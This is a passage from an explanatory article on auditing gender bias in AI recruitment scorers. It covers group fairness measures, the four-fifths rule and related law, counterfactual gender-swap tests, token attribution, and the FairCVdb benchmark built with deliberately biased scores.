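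Recall reflects how many good candidates the model misses, but not how many weaker ones it shortlists. Suppose a shortlist contains 35 of the 50 best men, 35 of the 50 best women and 30 weaker men. Recall is 70% for both genders, although all the weaker candidates on the list are men. The false positive rate, the share of each gender's weaker candidates who are shortlisted, would show this difference. In the main example, it is 5.8% for men (26 of 450) and 0.7% for women (3 of 450).

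Precision by gender starts from the shortlist instead:

precision = P(*B* = 1 | *L* = 1, *Z* = 1)

for women, and likewise for men. In the example, 27 of the 30 women on the list deserve their place, or 90%, but only 44 of the 70 men, or 63%. It would be easy to read this as the model being kinder to women, or better at judging them. In fact women's precision is high because the model held them to a higher standard, so that few got through without being outstanding. The women hired by the prejudiced manager in Rambachan and Roth's analysis outperform comparable men for the same reason.

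A gap in precision between genders does not by itself show that the classifier holds one gender to a higher standard. Precision averages over everyone on the shortlist, while a higher standard affects the candidates near the cut-off. If one gender has more candidates far above the cut-off, its precision can be higher even when the standard is the same for both.

A simple identity connects these measures. For each gender,

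selection rate = share of applicants who are among the best × recall / precision

A group's selection rate equals its share of positive labels times recall, divided by precision. This gives 10% × 54% / 90% = 6% for women and 10% × 88% / 63% = 14% for men. The ratio of 0.43 therefore reflects both lower recall and higher precision for women.

The identity also shows why no scorer can satisfy every criterion when the genders differ in their share of the best candidates. Suppose 60 of the best 100 were men and 40 were women. A flawless model would shortlist exactly those people, with 100% recall and precision for both genders, but its selection-rate ratio would be 0.67. Raising the ratio to 1 would mean replacing ten of the best men with ten women who are not among the best. Whether that is desirable depends largely on whether one trusts the definition of "best".

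Orgad and colleagues use more general versions of these comparisons, based on the probabilities a model gives each class and not just its final decision. Independence compares the predictions for women with those for everyone, as statistical parity does. Separation makes the same comparison among people with the same true label, such as teachers, so it covers both recall and false positives. Sufficiency takes people with the same prediction and compares women's true labels with everyone's, so it corresponds to precision. These versions can detect a gap before it changes any decision, but they produce a sum of distances between distributions, which is much harder to explain to an employer than a count such as "23 of the 50 best women were left off".

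### Many occupations at once

Some studies classify people into occupations instead of ranking them for a job. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, introduced the biography dataset of that name and measured the TPR gap separately for each occupation *y*:

Gap(*y*) = P(*Ŷ* = *y* | *Y* = *y*, woman) − P(*Ŷ* = *y* | *Y* = *y*, man)

Here *Y* is the person's actual occupation and *Ŷ* the predicted one. A negative value means that the classifier correctly labels women in that occupation less often than it does men. This matters because a recruiter who searches for surgeons won't find a surgeon the software has labelled a nurse.

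Surgeons are also the paper's main example. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A classifier based on which words a biography contained recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women were just 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the minority gender's share always shrinks like this when that gender also has the lower true positive rate. This is because the ratio of women to men among the people correctly identified equals the original ratio multiplied by the women's true positive rate divided by the men's, which for surgeons is 0.545/0.71, or about 0.77.

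If a second classifier with the same rates then screened the candidates who passed, women's share would fall to about 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds, letting the gap change with the share of women, and found that the imbalance kept growing. The problem is milder at the invented company, where women are half of the best candidates but 38% (27 of 71) of those it correctly identifies.

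With 28 occupations there are 28 gaps, and a study needs some way to summarise them. Averaging them is a bad idea because positive and negative gaps cancel out. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, take the root mean square:

RMS gap = √[(1/*C*) Σ Gap(*y*)²]

where *C* is the number of occupations. Squaring removes the signs and gives large gaps more weight, which is what Romanov and colleagues wanted, since they were more concerned with reducing the larger biases. Four gaps of 5 points have an RMS of 5, but three gaps of zero and one of 20 have an RMS of 10, although the average size is the same. They also report the largest single gap, for anyone who cares about the worst case. Orgad and colleagues add up the absolute gaps, which gives a total that grows with the number of occupations.

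None of these summaries shows whether the errors follow stereotypes. To test this, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correlation, across occupations, between the gap and the share of women. A strong positive correlation means the classifier tends to recognise women more reliably than men in mostly female occupations and less reliably in mostly male ones. Their three classifiers, all older than BERT, had correlations between 0.71 and 0.86.

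The correlation has the opposite weakness. As Orgad and colleagues point out, it doesn't depend on how large the gaps are. Three invented classifiers illustrate the difference. Each covers three occupations, in which women are 10%, 50% and 90% of the workforce.

| TPR gaps in the three occupations (points) | Average gap | RMS gap | Largest gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
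| −1, 0, +1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| −20, 0, +20 | 0 | 16.3 | 20 | 1 |
| +15, −30, +15 | 0 | 21.2 | 30 | 0 |

The first classifier is almost harmless despite its perfect correlation. The third treats women in the middle occupation very badly but shows no stereotypical pattern. Reporting only one of the last three columns could easily mislead readers.

The RMS gap counts every occupation equally, regardless of size. Bias in Bios contains 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers, and gaps for small occupations are noisy. If an occupation has 50 women and 300 men in the test data, and a perfectly fair classifier has an 80% chance of recognising each person, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about six points. Squaring makes negative errors positive, so this noise doesn't cancel out across occupations, and even a fair classifier will have an RMS gap above zero.

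### Small pools and short lists

Chance can also produce a gap in a single shortlist, but it is not a plausible explanation for the 70 to 30 split in the example. If the company had drawn its 100 names at random, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur less than once in 10,000 draws.

If the pool were a tenth the size, and the company shortlisted seven of 50 men and three of 50 women, the selection rates would still be 14% and 6%, and the ratio would still be 0.43. But a lottery would produce a split at least this uneven about 32% of the time, so the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a figure below 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of women's rate to men's, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 0.28 to 0.65 in the large pool and from 0.12 to 1.56 in the small one. Values above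 1 favour women, so the small pool's data are compatible with both severe bias against women and a considerable preference for them. The company would need more data before it could conclude that its shortlisting is fair.

Recall is noisier than the ratio because it uses only the best candidates. In the large pool, the gap of 34 points has a confidence interval of about 18 to 50 points. The small pool would have five outstanding women, and overlooking one more of them would cut women's recall by 20 points. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested on 4,800 candidates, but calculated recall only for the best 100. Their published values imply that 51 of these were women, so one more or one fewer of them on the list changes women's recall by two points. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys warn that dividing candidates further, such as by both gender and ethnicity, would make measures based on the top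 100 even noisier.

These calculations treat the model as fixed, but training is partly random. For example, the scoring head starts with random weights, so two heads trained on identical data can produce different shortlists. A small gap from a single training run is therefore unreliable, even with a large test set. For this reason, Orgad and colleagues trained each of their models ten times with different random seeds. Romanov and colleagues averaged over four runs.

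The length of the shortlist also matters. The table below assumes that men's and women's scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and that men's average is 0.46 standard deviations higher. The rows differ only in the share of applicants shortlisted.

| Share of all applicants on the shortlist | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.3% | 73.7% | 0.85 |
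| 50% | 59.1% | 40.9% | 0.69 |
| 25% | 32.2% | 17.8% | 0.55 |
| 10% | 13.9% | 6.1% | 0.44 |
| 2% | 3.03% | 0.97% | 0.32 |

The scorer is the same in every row, but its ratio falls from 0.85 to 0.32 as the company becomes more selective, because the tails of two bell curves differ by a larger factor further from the center. A bias that has little effect when a company rejects only the lowest-scoring fifth can sharply reduce women's chances of getting a competitive job.

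Comparisons between studies should therefore account for shortlist length. Peña and colleagues shortlisted 500 of 4,800 candidates, or about 10%, while Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys shortlisted 100 of the same number, or about 2%. The second study's ratios would probably be lower even if its scorers were no more biased. An auditor should use the employer's actual shortlist length, and preferably report results for several lengths.

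### When the test labels are biased

Recall, precision and the TPR gap all require knowing which candidates deserved to succeed. An employer usually has only its past assessors' judgements, which the model also learned from. Developers normally set aside part of this data to test whether the model has merely memorised its training examples. This test cannot detect label bias, because the same assessors labelled both parts.

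Suppose the assessors at the invented company had marked women down, and their own top 100 was the same 70 men and 30 women that the model shortlisted. Measured against the assessors' list, the model makes no mistakes and has no TPR gap, even though it misses 23 women who are truly among the best candidates.

A fair model would look worse. Suppose a rival model shortlists exactly the 50 men and 50 women who are truly best. The assessors' list includes 44 of those men and 27 of those women, which gives the following results:

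| Model | Labels used for testing | Men's recall | Women's recall | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the assessors | Assessors' top 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies the assessors | Truly best 100 | 88% | 54% | 71% |
| Finds the truly best | Assessors' top 100 | 63% | 90% | 71% |
| Finds the truly best | Truly best 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An auditor who had only the assessors' labels would conclude that the fair model was inaccurate and biased against men, and would recommend the model that discriminates against women.

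Measures of accuracy have the same problem, because a model that uses clues to gender has a lower error when tested against biased scores. When choosing between versions of a model, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys therefore accepted an increase in error of up to 30% on the original biographies, and up to 10% on the scrubbed ones, if it came with a lower KL divergence.

The mean gap, the KL divergence and the selection-rate ratio don't use the test labels, so biased labels can't distort them. For the model that copies the assessors, the selection-rate ratio is 0.43 whichever list is treated as correct. These measures are therefore a useful check when the TPR gap is small, though they can't show how much of a gender difference reflects qualifications.

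The best solution is a set of labels known to be fair, which synthetic data can provide. In FairCVdb, the neutral score is a weighted sum of a candidate's competencies and labour sector. Human resources experts set the weights, and gender is not an input. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys rightly train on the biased scores and use the neutral ones to calculate recall. But the neutral scores are fair only because the dataset's creators defined merit by a formula. The test shows whether a scorer reproduces a penalty that someone deliberately added to that formula, not whether it can identify good employees.

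An employer can instead remove explicit signs of gender from a sample of past applications and ask new assessors to grade them against written criteria. The sample must include rejected applicants, since the women whom the model wrongly rejected will be among them. It must also be large, because estimating a recall gap to within ten points, when recall is around 70%, takes about 160 of the best candidates of each gender. If one applicant in ten is that strong, a random sample would need about 1,600 men and 1,600 women. The employer can reduce these numbers by sampling promising applications more heavily and weighting the results to compensate.

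New assessors may share the old ones' prejudices, though, and may guess the applicant's gender from what remains in the text. Written criteria make graders more consistent, as they did for the recruiters who graded the Emory résumés, but graders can agree and all be wrong. If the criteria reward something men are more likely to have for reasons unrelated to the job, such as an unbroken career, careful grading will only apply that bias more uniformly.

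The third option is to wait and see how the people hired perform. If the invented company hired everyone on its shortlist and measured their work perfectly, it could calculate that precision was 63% for men and 90% for women. It could not calculate recall, because it would never learn that 23 of the women and six of the men it had turned away were excellent. An employer could get this missing information by hiring some low-scoring applicants at random, but few would agree to. Managers' reviews and length of service can also carry the biases described earlier.

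Bias in Bios largely avoids the problem of prejudiced assessors because its labels are the occupations stated in the biographies. A TPR gap there means that the classifier failed to recognise women who call themselves surgeons. But the dataset contains no hiring decisions, so it can't be used to test whether a model would reproduce an employer's bias.

### The four-fifths rule and legal requirements

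The best-known threshold for these measures is the American four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. Mujtaba and Mahapatra describe an employer that hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.5 and the employer fails the test. The invented company also fails, with a ratio of 0.43.

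Peña and colleagues treat the rule as a rough guide, since a low ratio suggests that discrimination may be occurring but doesn't establish it. One reason for caution is that a fair process can fail the rule by chance. If a company drew ten names by lot from 50 men and 50 women, it would fail about 74% of the time, because only a five–five split would pass. A six–four split already gives a ratio of 0.67. Even with 100 names drawn from 1,000, the lottery would fail about a quarter of the time. In a very large pool, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance can still pass. For example, if 5,400 of 50,000 men and 4,600 of 50,000 women were shortlisted, the ratio would be 0.85. It therefore makes sense to report a significance test or confidence interval with the ratio.

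The rule's official standing in the United States has weakened. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC told its field offices in September 2025 to close all investigations of disparate-impact charges, which are based on unequal effects rather than intent, by the end of that month. NT Lakis reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' framework was inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, and the federal government's personnel office removed the guidelines from its own regulations, effective 31 July. The EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive rules on the guidelines, and its agenda projected final action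 in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. It had issued no final rule when National Law Review described the plan.

Withdrawing guidelines doesn't repeal a statute, and state and local laws impose separate duties. DLA Piper's *US federal* bulletin on the Justice Department's opinion advises employers to continue monitoring adverse impact. For an auditor, the ratio measures the same thing whether or not a federal agency enforces a threshold for it.

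New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, prohibits employers from screening candidates with automated decision tools unless the tools have had a bias audit and the employers disclose their use. The city's 2023 audit rules require selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. For tools that produce a score, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This corresponds to the 50% row in the table on list length, where the ratio was 0.69, so such an audit can make a scorer look much less biased than it is for an employer who interviews only the top 2%. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems for recruitment and candidate evaluation as high-risk. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys summarise the resulting obligations as covering bias mitigation, transparency and human oversight. The Act's obligations take effect in stages,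 so employers need to check the current timetable to see which already apply.

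## Testing whether a candidate's score depends on gender

Group measures compare different people, so a gap in scores may come from a gap in qualifications. A counterfactual swap avoids this by comparing each application with a copy that differs only in its signals of gender. If the score changes, something in the edit caused the change.

### How to run a counterfactual swap

De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the gender words in online biographies and recorded which predicted occupations changed. Among the female rappers whom their classifier recognised only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7% as models. An audit of a recruitment scorer needs scores as well as labels:

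1. Draw a random sample of real applications, half from women and half from men.
2. Make a second version of each one, changing the first name, pronouns and titles throughout. A single leftover "she" makes the text contradictory.
3. Score both versions with the same trained model, leaving the numerical features alone.
4. Subtract the score of the man's version from the score of the woman's version, whichever was the original. The average of these differences is the mean paired difference.
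5. Calculate a confidence interval from the spread of the differences.
6. Apply the employer's cut-off to both versions, and count how many decisions flip in each direction.

The second step, swapping the gendered words, is harder than it looks. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) uses a fixed list that exchanges "he" with "she", "himself" with "herself" and "Mr" with "Ms". But "her" becomes "his" in "her degree" and "him" in "the firm promoted her", so software has to identify the word's grammatical role. The auditor also has to decide whether to change "husband". If it stays, the new version describes a man with a husband, and the test also measures how the model treats gay men.

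Here is an invented example with ten applications and a cut-off of 70 points:

| Application | Score as a woman | Score as a man | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 66 | −4 | Rejected both times |
| 2 | 71 | 74 | −3 | Shortlisted both times |
| 3 | 68 | 73 | −5 | Shortlisted only as a man |
| 4 | 80 | 82 | −2 | Shortlisted both times |
| 5 | 55 | 56 | −1 | Rejected both times |
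| 6 | 77 | 81 | −4 | Shortlisted both times |
| 7 | 69 | 72 | −3 | Shortlisted only as a man |
| 8 | 48 | 47 | +1 | Rejected both times |
| 9 | 85 | 88 | −3 | Shortlisted both times |
| 10 | 73 | 79 | −6 | Shortlisted both times |

The mean paired difference is −3 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, so the standard error of their mean is 2/√10, or 0.63. With ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way, from −4.4 to −1.6. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the same twenty scores had come from twenty different people, the standard error would have been 5.3 points, too large to distinguish a three-point gap from chance.

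Two of the ten decisions flip, both against the woman. This is weak evidence on its own, because two random flips would go the same way half the time. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, uses only the pairs with different decisions, because only those are evidence of a preference. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo approved only the man in 1,750 of 48,048 pairs and only the woman in 827. Decisions differed in 5.4% of pairs, but the net advantage for men was 1.9 percentage points, so reporting only the 5.4% would have greatly overstated the bias.

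### Telling gender from noise

Some flips happen because language models react to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and the chatbot DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, and the difference was not statistically significant. The flips were therefore not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

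Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each swap with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. Bigger edits cause more flips. On one medical question, a small Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%.

Random reactions to wording raise some scores and lower others, so they tend to cancel out in the mean paired difference but not in the flip rate. The mean can also detect a bias that rarely flips a decision. Yang and colleagues asked the chatbot Qwen3-32B whether 4,472 biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce an even chance to 38%. But few biographies were close to even odds, and the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did.

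That shift is easy to detect but small, at about 0.03 standard deviations of the model's scores. The three-point difference in the invented example is about 0.25 standard deviations. An auditor should give the difference in both forms, because a large enough sample can make even a trivial effect statistically significant.

Names also need controls, since a model may score a rare name differently because it is rare, whatever the gender. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) therefore matches names by how often they occur in a large collection of text. It also tests edits unrelated to gender, such as swapping random characters and replacing line breaks with spaces.

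### A swap test on BERT

Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) ran gender swaps on BERT in *FairNVT*, while testing a method for reducing bias that inserts adapters (small trainable layers) between BERT's frozen layers. Their comparison model was a BERT occupation classifier without the method. The paper describes BERT as frozen but calls this model's training "standard fine-tuning", so it is unclear whether the results apply to a frozen or a fine-tuned BERT.

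The largest change was in a biography containing the words "nurse practitioner". The classifier gave "nurse" a probability of 92% when the biography used "Melissa" and "she", but 62% when it used "Miles" and "he". A photographer got 80% as a man and 66% as a woman. Not all the changes followed stereotypes. One doctor got 83% as a woman and 72% as a man.

Across nine pairs that Tang and colleagues print, the woman's version scored lower in five and higher in four. The mean paired difference is only 1.6 percentage points in the women's favour, although the average absolute difference is 8.3 points. Opposite effects cancel out in the mean, as they do when TPR gaps are averaged, so an auditor should calculate the mean for each occupation separately. The predicted occupation stayed the same in all nine pairs, so the flip rate would not show the effect either.

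These pairs are illustrations rather than a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate average bias. Tang and colleagues also plot the classifier's confidence for 100 random biographies before and after swapping. But two such distributions can look identical even if every score has changed, provided the gains and losses balance. Plotting the change in each biography's score would be more informative.

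### What a swap leaves in place

A model can pass a swap test and still penalise women, because the swap doesn't change mentions of hobbies, women's colleges or career breaks. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) calls the swapped texts in the original biography test flawed because other factors correlated with gender stay the same.

The formula for a learned penalty shows how much a swap can miss. If gender words carry no information about merit, swapping an application from man to woman changes its score by

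−*d* · [*q*(woman's version) − *q*(man's version)]

where *d* is again the penalty and *q* the probability that the candidate is a woman. In an ordinary biography, changing every "he" to "she" takes *q* from near 0 to near 1, so the swap reveals almost the whole penalty. Now suppose the system deletes names, pronouns and titles before scoring. The two versions become identical, and the difference is exactly zero for every applicant. But if the remaining words still reveal gender 77% of the time, a ten-point penalty in the labels leaves women about three points behind in the simple case worked out earlier. The swap test would give this scorer a perfect result.

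Such clues can be faint in recommendation letters. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports retraining classifiers to guess the applicant's gender after all explicit gender words were changed to their female forms. DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fell from above 0.95 to 0.577 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both genders equally. RoBERTa reached 0.553 on the changed letters, and random guessing would give about 0.5.

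Group gaps and swap results can also differ. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, fine-tuned BERT to detect hate speech. The share of hateful comments the model missed differed by 12 percentage points between those mentioning women and those mentioning men, yet swapping the gender words changed its predicted probability by only 0.7 points on average. The group gap might come from proxies or from real differences between the comments, and the swap can't distinguish between these causes.

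The reverse problem also occurs: a swap can reveal a dependence on gender that didn't come from biased labels. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, analyse classifiers that exploit a misleading correlation. Under their assumptions, swapping a text from man to woman multiplies the odds of a positive prediction by

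[P(woman | positive) / P(woman | negative)] ÷ [P(man | positive) / P(man | negative)]

where the probabilities are the shares of women and men among the positive and negative training examples. Suppose women make up 20% of past hires and 50% of rejections. The ratio is then (0.2/0.5) ÷ (0.8/0.5), or 0.25, and a man with an even chance of being hired would drop to 20% as a woman. This would happen even if every past decision was fair and the women who applied simply had less experience. A swap shows that the model uses gender, but not that it learned to do so from biased labels.

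### Changing the name or rewriting the text

An auditor can change more or less of an application, and each choice answers a different causal question.

| What changes | Question |
|---|---|
| First name only | Would the same application score differently under another name? |
| Name, pronouns and titles | Does the score depend on the gender stated in the text? |
| Every sign of gender, with qualifications kept the same | Does the score depend on gender however the text expresses it? |

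One way to test whether a score depends on gender is to change only the candidate's name, as researchers do in field experiments when they send employers matching applications under different names. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) applies this method to the chatbot model Llama-3.1-8B, inserting each name into the same 270 biographies per occupation. The model recognised an occupation more often when the name matched the occupation's stereotypical gender. Because every name appeared in the same biographies, differences in careers can't explain the result. But the test measures only the effect of a name, which may be weak in a text full of pronouns.

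Rewriting the whole text deals with more proxies but requires more judgement. Matton and colleagues use a language model to change only the parts that express gender. Their theory assumes that the model leaves everything relevant to the label unchanged and that, among people with the same label, gender doesn't affect that relevant content. This is reasonable for an occupation and a pronoun, but not for many careers. "Captain of the women's chess club" can become "captain of the men's chess club" without changing the achievement. But if a woman took three years off to raise children, deleting the break gives the man's version three more years of experience, while keeping it leaves a proxy for gender in place. The auditor has to decide whether the break is legitimately relevant to her qualifications before the test can measure the effect of gender.

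Even a perfect rewrite doesn't show how the applicant would have fared if she had lived as a man, since she might have had a different education and career.

Automatic edits can also be unnatural. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives examples from résumés, including "Neil" changed to "Neila" and a job title changed to "male Director of Information Technology". A model might lower the score because the text is odd. Swapping in both directions helps to separate this effect from that of gender. Suppose men's applications lose five points when rewritten as women's, and women's gain one point when rewritten as men's. If any edit lowers the score by *e* points and being a woman lowers it by *g*, then *g* + *e* = 5 and *g* − *e* = 1, so gender accounts for three points and awkwardness for two. This works only if the edits are equally awkward in both directions. Matton and colleagues warn that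 they may not be, since one gender may need longer or less fluent rewrites.

### Token attribution with integrated gradients

A swap tests words that the auditor already suspects. Token attribution can suggest others by dividing a model's score among the words of an application. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method.

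The method starts with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. For text, this might be a row of zeros in place of each word's vector. The software then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real application, blending the two in small steps. At each step it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if each input number increased slightly. It averages the gradients along the path and multiplies each average by the total change in that number:

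attribution of input *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*α*

Here *F* is the model, *x* the application, *x′* the baseline and *α* the fraction of the path covered. Adding up the attributions of a token's 768 numbers gives one value for the token.

The path is necessary because the gradient at the end can be misleading. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, as if the input had no effect. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the input's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole increase in the score.

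In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the application's score and the baseline's score. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference, and they advise developers to check this.

Peña and colleagues applied the method to their scorers, which used frozen BERT and RoBERTa and were trained on biased scores. Their baseline was a text of only padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length, with all numerical features set to zero. They counted how often each token was among the 20 most influential in an application, separately for men and women in each of four job sectors. After removing stop words and uninformative verbs and adverbs, they kept the 30 tokens with the highest counts for each of the eight groups.

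The lists contained the expected gender words, along with others that fit stereotypes:

| Sector | Women's lists | Men's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Education | "children" (BERT and RoBERTa), "husband" (BERT), "psychology", "health" | "technology", "engineering", "economics" |
| Healthcare | "family" (BERT) | |
| Law | "family" (RoBERTa) | |

"Husband" is the most suspicious word, since it has nothing to do with teaching and most people who mention a husband are women. "Children" is less clear. Peña and colleagues acknowledge that the word is expected in education, but point out that it is missing from the men's list.

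Its absence there doesn't prove that the word drives the penalty. Suppose "children" is among the 20 most influential tokens whenever it occurs, for men and women alike, but occurs in 30% of women's biographies and 10% of men's. It will appear three times as often in the women's count even if its effect on the score is the same for both. A list of influential words also doesn't show whether each one raised or lowered the score.

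These words could also matter for a reason other than gender bias. The neutral scores in FairCVdb depend partly on the candidate's sector, so even a fair scorer has to infer the sector from the biography, and "children" and "technology" could help it do so. Comparing the lists with those from scorers trained on neutral scores would help check this, but Peña and colleagues report lists only for the biased scorers. They later masked the listed words and retrained the scorers, which largely closed the gender gap, but they masked names and explicit gender words at the same time.

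Sundararajan and colleagues say that integrated gradients doesn't explain how inputs interact, and in BERT the effect of "children" depends on the words around it. A more serious limit is that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at showing what happens when an input changes, unless the user makes further assumptions about the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For example, if increasing an input from its baseline takes the score from 50 up to 70 and then down to 60, the attribution is +10, even though a further increase would lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again.

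Attributions can still be useful in practice, despite the theorem. Wang and colleagues compared 16 variants of attribution methods with the results of swaps on their hate-speech models. The best variants were good at identifying which predictions would change most when the group changed. For BERT, the best was occlusion, which removes a word and records the change in output. But attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. They are therefore most useful for finding suspicious words, which an auditor can then test directly, for example by replacing "husband" with "spouse".

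### A measuring procedure

The following procedure combines these tests to find out whether a scorer reproduces bias from its labels:

1. **Train a control model.** Train one model on neutral labels and another on biased labels, with the same applications, encoder and settings. An employer without neutral labels can train one model on its existing scores and another on the same scores with, say, five extra points taken off every woman's. This won't reveal how biased the original scores were, but it will show how much of a known penalty gets through.
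2. **Compare groups.** On applicants whom neither model has seen, calculate the mean gap, selection-rate ratio and recall by gender at the employer's real shortlist length. Use neutral labels for recall if they exist.
3. **Run swaps.** Swap in both directions, and compare the results with paraphrases that change as many tokens. Report the mean paired difference, its confidence interval and the flips each way.
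4. **Probe the representations.** Test how well a probe predicts gender from the original text and from text without explicit gender words. One probe of each kind is enough for a frozen encoder. After full fine-tuning, probe both models.
5. **Look for influential words.** Run token attribution on both models and list the words that matter more in the one with biased labels. Edit those words in men's and women's applications and score them again.
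6. **Repeat with several random seeds.** Train both models from the same set of seeds, ideally about ten, and report the average and spread of every measure.
7. **Compare the model's gap with the gap in its labels.** Subtract the control model's mean gap from the biased model's, and divide by the gap that the bias added to the labels.

Suppose women average 0.3 points less than men in the neutral labels and 5.3 points less in the biased ones, so the bias added 5 points to the gap. If the control model has a gap of 0.2 points and the model trained on the biased labels has a gap of 4.2, that training added 4 points, and the model reproduced 80% of the bias. A figure above 100% would mean the model amplified the bias. If the figure is well above zero but the swaps make no difference to the scores, the model is probably getting its information about gender from proxies.

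## Scorers trained on deliberately biased scores

A group at the Autonomous University of Madrid built FairCVdb, a dataset with both neutral and biased scores, so that researchers could train the same scorer once on each. That group and another in Brussels have since used it to test scorers based on BERT and RoBERTa.

### How FairCVdb was built

The first version, from 2020, contained no text. Peña and colleagues generated 24,000 profiles, each with a photograph of a real face and 12 numerical features that they called competencies. Eight of these features recorded how well the candidate knew a particular language. The researchers drew education levels from US census figures without distinguishing between men and women.

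Peña, Serna and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*, added a name and a short biography to each profile. They also reduced the number of languages to three, which left seven competencies:

| Competency | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Education | 0.2 to 1, in steps of 0.2 |
| Availability | 0.2 to 1, in steps of 0.2 |
| Previous experience | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2 |
| Recommendation letter | 0 or 1 |
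| Each of three languages | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2 |

The biographies are real and come from Bias in Bios. They cover ten occupations in four sectors: journalism and audiovisual work, law and administration, healthcare, and education. Each sector has 6,000 biographies, half of them about women. The researchers left out the first sentence of each biography because it gives the person's name and occupation. They matched each biography to a profile of the same gender but don't mention matching qualifications, so a surgeon's biography may accompany the lowest education score.

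The neutral score is a weighted sum:

*T* = *β* + *α*₁*x*₁ + … + *α*₇*x*₇ + *αₛS*

Here *x*₁ to *x*₇ are the competencies, and the *α*s are weights that the researchers set by hand after consulting a recruitment expert. *S* is the candidate's suitability, which is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on the sector, to simulate an employer who prefers people from some fields. The term *β* is a small amount of random noise, so two candidates with the same competencies don't always get the same score. Gender does not appear in the formula.

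The scorers that the Madrid group later built on BERT and RoBERTa receive the seven competencies and the biography, but not *S*, so they have to infer the sector from the biography. Nothing else in the biography affects the neutral score. In a real application, the text also describes the person's achievements, so a scorer can learn much more from it.

The researchers made the biased scores by subtracting a penalty from the women's neutral scores. In the notation used earlier, the biased score is *T* − *dZ*, where *Z* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Neither the 2020 paper nor the 2023 paper gives the size of *d*. *Symbolic AI for XAI* (Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2020), which reports work on the first version by members of the same group, describes adding 0.2 to men's scores and nothing to women's. Raising men's scores has the same effect on the ranking as lowering women's by the same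 amount.

The version with biographies seems to have a smaller penalty. Petkova, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2025), in *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment*, trained a BERT-based scorer on the biased scores. Its predictions differed from the biased scores by 0.018 on average, and from the neutral scores by 0.050. The two sets of scores must therefore differ by between 0.032 and 0.068 on average. If half the candidates are women and every woman loses *d*, that average difference is *d*/2, so *d* is between about 0.06 and 0.14, which is consistent with a penalty of 0.1 but not 0.2.

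Ortega and colleagues also mention adding some random links between gender and two of the 12 original features, which could make the competencies a proxy for gender. But in the 2020 experiments, the scorer that received only the competencies scored men and women alike despite its biased training scores, so any links in that data must have been too weak to bias its scores.

A deliberately added penalty makes cause and effect easy to separate, but it is simpler than real prejudice. Every woman's score is lowered by the same amount, and the training set contains about 9,600 examples of the pattern. A scorer that learns this uniform penalty might miss a less consistent one.

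### Four scorers and two sets of scores

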